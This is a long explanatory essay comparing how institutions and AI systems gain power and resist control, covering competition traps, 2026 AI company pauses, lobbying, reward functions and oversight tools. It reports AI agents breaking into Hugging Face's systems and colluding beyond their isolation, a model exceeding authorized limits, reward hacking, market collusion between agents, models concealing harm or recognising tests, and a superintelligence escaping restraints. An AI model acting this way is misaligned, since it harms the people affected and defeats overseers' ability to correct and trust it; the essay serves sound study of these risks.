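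Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes a passage in which Alexander wrote that imagining the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it resembles one, so he didn't mean that the economy has a will of its own.

In one of his examples, coffee growers discover a poisonous pesticide that increases their crop. Their customers don't know about it, and the government hasn't yet banned it. A grower who refuses to use it has less coffee to sell than her neighbours, and if the price falls she may lose her farm.

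Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* repeats another example, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700. But an owner who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. He earns $999, the others earn $699, and his waste costs them $999 in total. They notice and switch off their own filters, until nobody is making any money. A pact to use filters doesn't help if any owner can quietly break it.

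The fish farm owners are harmed by their own competition and can see it coming, whereas DuPont's executives protected a profit by letting other people bear the harm. Replacing the farm owners with kinder people would help only if the new owners were willing to earn less than their neighbours indefinitely.

Alexander thought four things limit such traps. People may have resources to spare, there may be physical limits on how much they can sacrifice, competitors may have to give people what they value to win, and competitors may coordinate. He expected technology to weaken these restraints.

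### Room for choice

Nintil replies that these traps require near-perfect competition, which hardly exists. Most firms earn more than they need to survive and can spend the difference, often called **slack**, on other things. The frying-pan factory, for example, could afford its $8 clean method when pans sold for $10, but not when they sold for $7.

The welfare theorem relies on perfect competition to show that a market is efficient, but perfect competition also removes the spare profit that a firm could spend on behaving decently. A monopolist that overcharges patients, by contrast, can easily afford to treat its waste. But spare profit only lets managers behave decently and doesn't make them do so. DuPont's managers went without the incinerator even though competition didn't force them to and it would have cost a tiny fraction of the profit they were protecting.

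Rivals can also cooperate. Nintil points out that people in business usually deal with each other repeatedly, which lets them reward good behaviour and punish bad. Two trawler companies could do this more easily than a thousand fish farmers who can't see whose filter is off. Some rivals stop competing altogether. The payment companies PayPal and X.com merged in 2000, after many of PayPal's staff had spent months working 100-hour weeks to beat X.com. Makers of cathode ray tubes, which were used in old television sets, formed a cartel to cut production in an orderly way as demand fell. But firms that can agree to stop hurting each other can also agree to raise prices at their customers' expense.

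Workers limit competition too. Nintil notes that a company that drives its staff harder than its rivals do will eventually run out of people who want to work there, at least if they can find work elsewhere.

A law can remove the temptation for everyone at once. A fish farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a fine of $300 a month would be enough to stop him if he were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the fine would have to be about $600. The farmers should welcome such a law, because each would earn $700 a month with it and nothing without it.

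Reputation works only if customers know what they are buying. *Moloch*, a LessWrong post about Alexander's essay, distinguishes contests won by doing extremely well on one measure from contests that require a minimum on several. Cheap coffee grown with a poisonous pesticide could win only the first kind. Once buyers learned about the pesticide, most would insist on coffee that was safe as well as cheap, and growers who used the pesticide would lose their customers.

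### The AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies provide a test of these arguments. Several of their chief executives say they want to proceed carefully, but their companies are competing for the same customers, investors and staff. If Alexander is right, we should expect a company to give up an expensive safety commitment that its rivals don't share.

Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. Its revised policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A fish farmer who reasoned the same way would pay for a filter only while he was earning comfortably more than his neighbours.

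Events since July point the other way. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

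The pauses are good evidence that competition left these companies some slack, but weaker evidence that any of them would let a rival get a year ahead. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when carrying on might have done the companies more harm, through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, than stopping did. Most of the pauses that had ended by October had lasted only weeks. The companies also kept releasing products. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

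Their leaders seem to see the problem much as Alexander does. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A company can probably bring in evaluators on its own, but slowing down would hurt it much more unless the others slowed down too.

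Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Even companies that agree to slow down may need a government's help, because a deal between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

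On 29 September six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). The fish farmers' pact had the same weakness, though auditors would make it harder to switch off a filter unnoticed.

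## How well can institutions gain resources and defend themselves, compared with people and AI systems?

The more money, skill and legal protection an institution has, the harder it is to restrain. Some argue that superintelligent AI would be about as manageable as companies have been, and how reassuring that is also depends on these advantages.

Nobody has built the machine in the last column of the table, so its entries are predictions.

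| | Person | Large company | State agency | AI systems, late 2026 | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Human | Human, minus time for meetings | Human, minus time for procedure | Much faster at reading and writing | Far faster at everything |
| Parallel work | Very little | Thousands of staff | Thousands of staff | Hundreds or thousands of copies | As many copies as its computers can run |
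| Quality of strategy | Varies | Rarely better than its best people | The same, within limits set by law | Superhuman in some games, uneven elsewhere | Better than any person's |
| Internal coordination | One mind | Slow, and staff have their own aims | Slow, and staff have their own aims | Fast but error-prone | Near perfect |
| Copying | None | Must hire and train | Must hire and train, within a budget | Quick, given enough computers | Quick, given enough computers |
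| Self-improvement | Learning | Training and reorganization | Training and reorganization | Does part of the work on its successors | Redesigns its own thinking |
| Legal rights | Full | Can own, contract and sue | Powers granted by law | None | None under present law |
| Wealth | Usually modest | Often billions of dollars | Public money | None of its own | Could grow quickly from little |
| Use of force | Self-defence | Guards, courts and police | Can compel people by law | No lawful use | Unknown |
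| Lifespan | About 80 years | Half leave the stock market within about 10 years | Often decades | Makers replace models quickly but can keep the files | No obvious limit |

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

According to Arbital, a company is superhuman at some tasks but not others, depending mostly on how well the work divides. Different teams can work on an airliner's wings, engines, wiring and landing gear, so Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone.

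Playing Go can't be split up among many people like this, because the value of each move depends on the others. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, when computers still played it badly. The company could put its strongest player in charge, but a thousand colleagues would hardly improve her game, and she would still lose to the world champion. If the company hired the champion, it would still play only about as well as the best human.

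Arbital's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat "the World", a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. The result fits the claim that large numbers of people together don't match one extraordinary player, but one game is slight evidence, and a company wouldn't have to vote on its moves.

Asking more people for ideas helps a little, but each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Suppose a company asks its staff for plans, and the plans' quality scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50, so that about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. On average, the best of 10 plans will score about 65, the best of 100 about 75 and the best of 1,000 about 82. Even these figures are optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognize the best plan. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo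 played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, but a committee of those commentators would probably have rejected the move.

Hiring more people also can't speed up steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, including 10 days of such steps. Ninety people could share the other 90 days of work and finish the job in 11 days, but no number of people could finish it in less than 10.

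In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, quality superintelligence thinks better, and **collective superintelligence** combines many minds into a system far more capable than any group of people today. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, says that companies come closest to the collective kind, though they fall short of it. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

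### Strategy and rivals

According to Arbital, planning a company's overall strategy is more like playing Go than designing an airliner. It argues that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. The chemical company that kept patching its coke ovens is one example.

Companies can combine what their employees know through an internal **prediction market**, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by June. Very few companies have one, possibly because managers dislike being embarrassed by the results, according to Arbital. Outside investors often see mistakes that a company's managers missed, so its share price may drop as soon as it announces a foolish plan. These claims are judgments rather than measurements, and investors can't assess a clever strategy that a company keeps secret.

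Companies can also improve themselves only so much. A company can train its staff and buy better software, but it can't change how its employees' brains work. According to Arbital, companies that try to improve how they think tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy, while a machine able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would probably gain much more from trying.

Because its staff are human, a company can plan across many fields, understand what other people want and deceive them, which a narrow machine like a chess program can't do. But its rivals, customers and regulators have the same abilities and think at the same speed. Even a very large company faces others of its size, larger alliances of companies, governments, and suppliers it can't do without.

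Outsiders can also put pressure on the people inside an institution. An executive might turn down a profitable deal for fear of being sued. In Arbital's example, a company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit.

A superintelligent machine might escape these restraints. Arbital suggests that its copies could cooperate perfectly, so outsiders couldn't use the threat of prison to set them against each other. If it thought fast enough, it could turn a two-month lead over rival projects into an overwhelming one. It might then invent technologies that made up for starting with little money or equipment, and could stop needing to trade with anyone.

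These claims depend on how much extra thinking can achieve in the physical world, which nobody knows. A year-long experiment still takes a year, however quickly the scientist thinks. But if even some of the claims are right, the reassuring argument is much weaker, because companies have been manageable partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to the machine. Arbital objects just as firmly to people who say that companies are the *real* danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

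### AI systems in 2026

Existing AI systems fall between the company and the hypothetical machine, with an odd mixture of strengths. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In early 2026, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cited a time horizon of nearly five hours for software tasks. By May, METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

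A model with a time horizon of 16 hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace an employee for two days. OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

AI has a clearer advantage in copying. A company has to find, hire and train another hundred engineers, but it mainly needs more computing power to run another hundred copies of a model. Arbel and colleagues mention a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subordinate agents on one task.

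More copies don't guarantee better work. The agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment often approved each other's code without checking it properly. But copies can cooperate on a large scale even when nobody wants them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, although they were supposed to work in isolation. If a manager tried to recruit 700 employees for a break-in, at least one of them would probably call the police.

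AI systems now also help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. No company can improve its human staff this way, though the AI isn't yet improving itself without people.

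### How long companies and agencies last

An institution can last without a wish to survive, as long as enough people gain from keeping it going. If large institutions were very good at defending themselves, we would expect them to last a long time.

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's lifespan from when it first reported sales in their database to when it stopped reporting them. The typical **half-life**, the time for half of a group of companies to disappear, was about ten years, with estimates from 7 to 12 years depending on the method.

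A listed company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with age. A company listed for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. With a constant half-life of ten years, a quarter of companies would remain after 20 years and about one in a thousand after a century. The steady risk is evidence against the idea that companies steadily entrench themselves as they age, although those that were larger at the start tended to last longer.

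But few of these companies failed outright. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the exits, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 28% had other causes. DuPont, founded in 1802, merged with its rival Dow in 2017, and the combined company split into three in 2019. DuPont's name, factories and products largely survived. The short half-life shows that listed companies often lose their independence, but their activities may continue.

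Courts seldom dissolve a large company for doing harm. DuPont and Wells Fargo both paid hundreds of millions of dollars or more and stayed in business. Perhaps the best-known case of a prosecution destroying a large firm is that of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which American prosecutors charged with obstructing justice in 2002. No court ordered the firm to close, but its clients left, and the conviction ended its work for public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron's accounts had lost their jobs, which helps explain why governments are reluctant to risk destroying a large company.

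Government agencies have a reputation for lasting forever. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. But this method misses any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so it leaves out many short-lived agencies. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the main government departments, and these agencies may be safer than independent ones.

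In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports.

Politics explained many of these terminations. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. Having a separate line in the federal budget, a rough sign of size, made little difference.

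James, Petrovsky and colleagues found something similar among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, but missing performance targets didn't put an agency at greater risk. An agency's best defence therefore seems to be political support and a law that is hard to repeal, rather than good work.

As with companies, an agency's work often continues after the organization closes. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the transport department. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it loses its name, place and some of its functions, even if many of its staff keep doing the same work elsewhere. Closing the office responsible for a harmful practice may therefore do little to end the practice.

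### What lobbying buys

Companies can also protect themselves and gain resources by influencing the law. American companies and trade associations account for more than 84% of interest groups' spending on lobbying the federal government, while groups that ordinary people join to support a cause account for about 2% (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*).

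One study suggests that companies earn very high returns on lobbying. In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a maximum tax rate of 5.25%, instead of up to 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies which had lobbied for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent doing so. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

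This calculation credits lobbying with the entire tax saving, as though the law would have had no chance without it. But Congress might have passed the law anyway, and Eli Lilly would have benefited from other companies' lobbying even if it had spent nothing. Let V be what a law is worth to a company, c what the company spends on lobbying, and d the amount by which that spending raises the law's chance of passing. The company's expected gain is then

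d × V − c

For Eli Lilly, the law's value (V) was about $2 billion and the spending (c) was $8.52 million. If the spending raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected net gain was about $11.5 million, a return of 135% rather than more than 20,000%. The spending was worthwhile if it raised the chance by more than about 0.43 percentage points.

Also, the tax holiday passed, but companies get nothing back for the money they spend lobbying for the many bills that fail. Stephen Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether such a large return was normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

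Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns*, avoided this problem by tracking 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007–08, whether or not they became law. She estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because companies on opposite sides cancelled out some of each other's efforts. A group lobbying alone would have needed to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points. The average return was still 137–152%, because the policies were worth so much. Kang's estimates leave out any influence lobbyists have over which policies reach Congress, and that influence could be more important.

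Lobbying probably doesn't regularly return 22,000%. De Figueiredo and Richter report that only about 10% of listed companies lobby on their own behalf. Many others pay trade associations to do it, and running a lobbying office may cost too much for a small firm, but more companies would probably lobby directly if the returns were reliably that high.

Political connections may matter more than the money spent on lobbying. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) found that American universities got almost nothing from lobbying for federal grants unless a legislator who represented them sat on a committee that allocates spending.

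### Getting the regulator on your side

A company can't lawfully tax its customers or shut down a competitor, but the state can do both. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that this power to coerce is the main thing an industry wants from government. His claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" became the classic statement of **regulatory capture**, the idea that regulators come to serve the businesses they regulate. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the term "regulatory capture" in the article.

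Stigler listed four things an industry may seek: money, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes, and help in fixing prices. He thought money, though the most obvious, was often the least attractive. American limits on oil imports, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He thought the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share of it. The limits cost each American only about $25 a year, too little to make most people study oil policy, while every refiner had a great deal at stake.

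Railways used regulation against lorries when lorries began to compete with them. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states in the early 1930s and found them stricter where railways mostly carried goods over short distances and so had more to fear from lorries. Limits were looser where more farmers owned lorries, which suggests that the railways had to contend with another powerful group. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were simply trying to protect the roads.

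An article in ProMarket fifty years later says that Stigler overclaims, and some of his own examples support this. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed any new major airlines since 1938, and that the number of licensed interstate road haulers had fallen even as their traffic grew enormously. Both industries kept their advantage for decades, but Congress later abolished the Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed the haulers.

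A rule that favours large companies isn't necessarily a result of regulatory capture, because it can also benefit the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes an essay in which the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of testing new drugs for safety. The tests may protect patients, but a large company can pay for them far more easily than a small one. Similarly, the costs of complying with the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

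### Should AI systems own things?

An AI system has no legal right to own anything. It can make payments if a person or company gives it access to an account, but the money belongs to the account's owner. An AI system could therefore build up wealth lawfully only in someone else's name.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or **A-corp**, which people would own but AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Delaware law, for example, requires a company's directors to be human, so AI systems couldn't run an ordinary company there.

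The proposal is meant to make it possible to hold someone responsible when an AI causes harm. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI to speed up her internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in other companies' models, and one of them connects her to a neighbour's network without permission. By the time the police arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision. Under the proposal, every action an A-corp took would need a secure digital certificate, so the police could trace it to the A-corp and its human owners.

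The owners might have had no way to foresee what happened, so Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. Whatever its goals, an AI needs money and computing power to pursue them. If an A-corp had to pay damages for harm it caused by breaking the law, the AI systems running it would have less of both, so they would have a reason to prevent such harm. They would also have a reason to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. A-corps that did this badly would waste their resources and disappear.

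That last step resembles Alchian's argument about firms and has the same limitation. Selection would favour A-corps that keep their resources, and those may not be the ones that treat people well. Damages also wouldn't deter an A-corp that expected not to be caught or, like the polluter with only $30 million, couldn't pay them. The certificates look more useful than the financial incentives, because an injured neighbour would at least know whom to sue. Giving AI systems control of property would also help them gain resources, which may be unwise if people can't keep control of the institutions they run.

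### Institutions that don't change

Institutions change partly because people leave and newcomers gradually drop old habits, as happened in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, in which groups estimated how far a light seemed to drift. An institution staffed by AI would not need newcomers, so it could lose this source of change.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay from the research organization Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. The essay assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It describes three things that stop institutions from lasting that long today and suggests how AI could overcome each.

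People forget or reinterpret what an institution's founders wanted. A written constitution preserves the founders' words, but later readers disagree about how they apply to new situations. An AI-run institution could store a complete AI mind that understood the original goals and consult it about each new case. It could keep copies in many places and use error correction to detect and repair damaged data.

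Second, an institution's human staff have goals of their own. AI staff might not, if their makers had learned to align them reliably. Their goals might still drift as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. It could also put important decisions to a vote among several copies. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would get it wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

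Third, outsiders can disrupt or destroy an institution. According to the essay, an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could prevent this by watching everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from arising. It could do so for at least millions of years if most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up and given it the means to defend itself.

The essay claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. Such permanence would not always be bad, since people might use it to protect democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. But it would be disastrous if the founders chose the wrong goals and left no way to change them.

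An ordinary company that replaced its staff with AI would gain much less protection. It might keep its methods and goals for as long as several generations of employees would have worked there. But its shareholders could still sell it to a rival, and a new owner could give the AI different instructions in an afternoon. A government agency that did the same would remain just as exposed to a hostile president with a majority in Congress.

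## Which lessons carry over between controlling institutions and aligning AI?

No instructions for an AI workforce can cover every situation. Employers have the same problem with human staff, and economists and lawyers have spent decades studying how people manage to work together anyway.

### Contracts with gaps

A **complete contingent contract** sets out what an agent will earn for every possible action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but that people can hardly ever write one. For example, a grocer might agree to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the grocer must pay for rotten peas, but the terms include neither exception.

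Developers who train an AI by trial and error have to write a **reward function**, a rule that scores what the AI does. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program scored highly by circling through the same targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers, like lawyers, can't foresee every such case, so they regard faulty reward functions as routine. The table lists the parallels they draw.

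| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every situation | Designers don't foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting take time and money | So does engineering |
| A court couldn't verify what happened | Nobody knows how to train an AI on it |
| Both sides expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| A judge can settle disputes later | Someone else can fill the gap later |
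| One side keeps information to itself | Designers hide information from the AI to help it learn, or an advanced AI hides some to protect its reward |

Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A removal worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations **implied terms**. Courts and customs supply them, which is why people can rely on contracts that leave a lot out.

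### What an AI would need

A designer might give the robot a list of human norms, but the list would have gaps too. A general rule, such as disturbing the room as little as possible, also fails in some cases. If the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make them sicker.

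Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI would need a human worker's ability to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, whatever their norms are. It would also have to count that condemnation as a reason not to act. This is different from learning what its user prefers, because a user may not care if the AI breaks a neighbour's vase.

In 2018 this was a proposal for research. *NormGym* (2026) tests something close to it by putting an AI agent into a community whose norms it doesn't know. The agent has to work out the norm and follow it while completing a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the task 95.7% of the time, but both completed it and followed the norm only 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did both 44.0% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%.

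The better models did more than copy the other agents. A follow-up tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had handled perfectly, but this time all the other agents also shared an irrelevant habit that no penalty enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never treated the habit as the norm. The norms were designed to be unfamiliar, so this test is harder than avoiding a vase, which a model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably already learned to do.

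The parallel with contracts is weaker on motives. A worker has interests of her own, so her employer has to make the job worth her while. An AI gets its goal from its designer and in principle has no other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that a conflict appears as soon as that goal differs from what the designer wanted, because the AI can then achieve its goal at the designer's expense.

They also concede that outside penalties seem hard to transfer, since a robot doesn't dread losing its job. They think shame and guilt have a closer counterpart in AI, because a designer could lower the AI's reward whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrong. But predicted disapproval is a proxy for whether the action is wrong. If the AI learned to avoid only the disapproval of people who find out, it could break a vase and hide the pieces.

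Another of their suggestions comes from the economics of ownership. When an owner can't specify what a manager should do, it can be best to sell the manager the firm, so that she bears the results of everything she decides. The AI counterpart is to reward a system for the wider results of its work. For example, the reward for a program that labels photographs for a social network might also depend on the network's size, advertising income and press coverage. An error like that of Google's software, which labelled black people as gorillas, would probably hurt all three. Such rewards would bring the program closer to what the company wants, but that can still harm the public, as it did when DuPont's managers kept using PFOA with the company's profits in view.

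### The edge of a rule

A company that obeys every rule may still do harm if it goes as far as the rules allow. Suppose a factory is allowed to release 100 kilograms of a chemical a day, and saves $50 for each kilogram it doesn't treat. An owner who wants only profit will release exactly 100. If the safe amount is 80, the factory will do harm every day without breaking the law.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines* that companies and AI systems both tend to push up to their limits, because both maximize something within those limits. This isn't true of every problem, since the best choice sometimes lies well inside the limits. To tell whether a rule is constraining a company, they suggest asking whether the company could earn more without it, and they take lobbying against rules as strong evidence that it often could.

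LaCroix and Bengio then draw a lesson for law from the history of AI. Programmers had limited success writing explicit rules for recognizing speech or translating a novel. Deep learning, in which a network of simple units learns from examples, did much better. One could rewrite such a network as a set of rules, but the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio think moral judgment is similarly hard to reduce to rules, so they would have lawmakers rely more on broad principles that people interpret, which leave fewer loopholes.

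They acknowledge that they don't list the differences between companies and learning machines. Some of those differences weaken the argument. A network improves from feedback on a huge number of examples, while a company may face a judge only a few times in a decade. A vague principle also gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it, and large companies can afford the best lawyers. The boat-racing program had no detailed rules to exploit and still found a way to score without racing. Deep learning's success suggests that machines can learn to recognize good conduct, but it is weaker evidence that they, or companies, will behave well.

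AI alignment can also draw lessons from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the law and to use legal methods of interpretation in unfamiliar cases. It presents this as a minimum standard for good behaviour. That standard can be very low. In 1984, for example, an AI could probably have released PFOA without breaking American chemicals law.

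### A ban and a fine

A well-written rule may also need enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents can collude when they interact even if each behaves well alone. They therefore think developers should govern groups of agents as societies govern people, with monitoring, assigned roles, penalties and rewards. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a simulated market in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*.

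Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to make of two products. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. A simplified example shows why they might collude. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit costs $10 to make. If both firms compete in both products, each makes 30 units of each product, the price is $40, and each firm makes a profit of $1,800. If each firm takes one product, it makes 45 units, sells them at $55, and makes a profit of $2,025. Buyers then get fewer goods at a higher price, and the firms can divide the products this way without communicating.

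In one version of the experiment, the agents were told only to make money. In another, their instructions also banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program monitored the quantities each firm made and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated offences, while firms that returned to competing earned credits against later penalties. The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran 90 markets in each version.

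| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, but enforcement reduced it in all six pairings. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of markets without rules and 5.6% of markets with enforcement.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the program penalized some of the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to score it. The researchers checked whether each firm specialized in one product and whether one firm dominated each product's sales. In the simple version above, if both firms made 22.5 units of each product, they would also sell at $55 and earn $2,025 each, but neither sign would reveal the collusion. A fall in the prices buyers pay would be better evidence of improvement.

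The program's task was also easier than most regulators'. It had data on every quantity the firms produced and could fine them almost at once, whereas DuPont went unpunished for decades. The experiment therefore supports enforcement where violations are easy to see, but it doesn't show how well enforcement would work on agents that can hide what they do.

### Six tools of control

Governments, owners and employees have several ways to control a harmful institution, and most have a counterpart for AI.

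**Liability** makes harm expensive for whoever causes it. A developer can similarly lower a model's reward during training whenever it does harm. The penalty comes immediately, so delay doesn't weaken it as it weakened the threat to DuPont, and the developer can repeat it in thousands of simulated cases. But developers can penalize only the harm they notice, and may therefore teach the model to conceal the rest, much as larger fines can encourage companies to hide evidence. After release, a court has to hold a person or company liable, because the model owns nothing. In work on adapting human measures against collusion to AI, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Idowu and others warn that it can be hard to tell which agent caused a harm, and that agents can change their identities.

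For **disclosure**, a developer can record every message an agent sends and every number inside the model, which is far more than any company's files contain. But researchers can interpret only some of the model's internal calculations. They can read any reasoning it writes out before answering, though this isn't always a reliable guide to how it reached the answer. Outsiders also depend on the developer to share these records, as the American environmental regulator depended on chemical companies to share theirs.

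The AI equivalent of an **outside audit** is testing by independent evaluators. They can put copies of a model in the same tempting situation repeatedly, which no auditor can do with a bank. If a model does something dangerous in one case out of a thousand, evaluators have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 independent tests (1 − 0.999^3000). This works only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better because it recognizes a test. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in this way, by installing software that detected the tests and cut pollution while they lasted.

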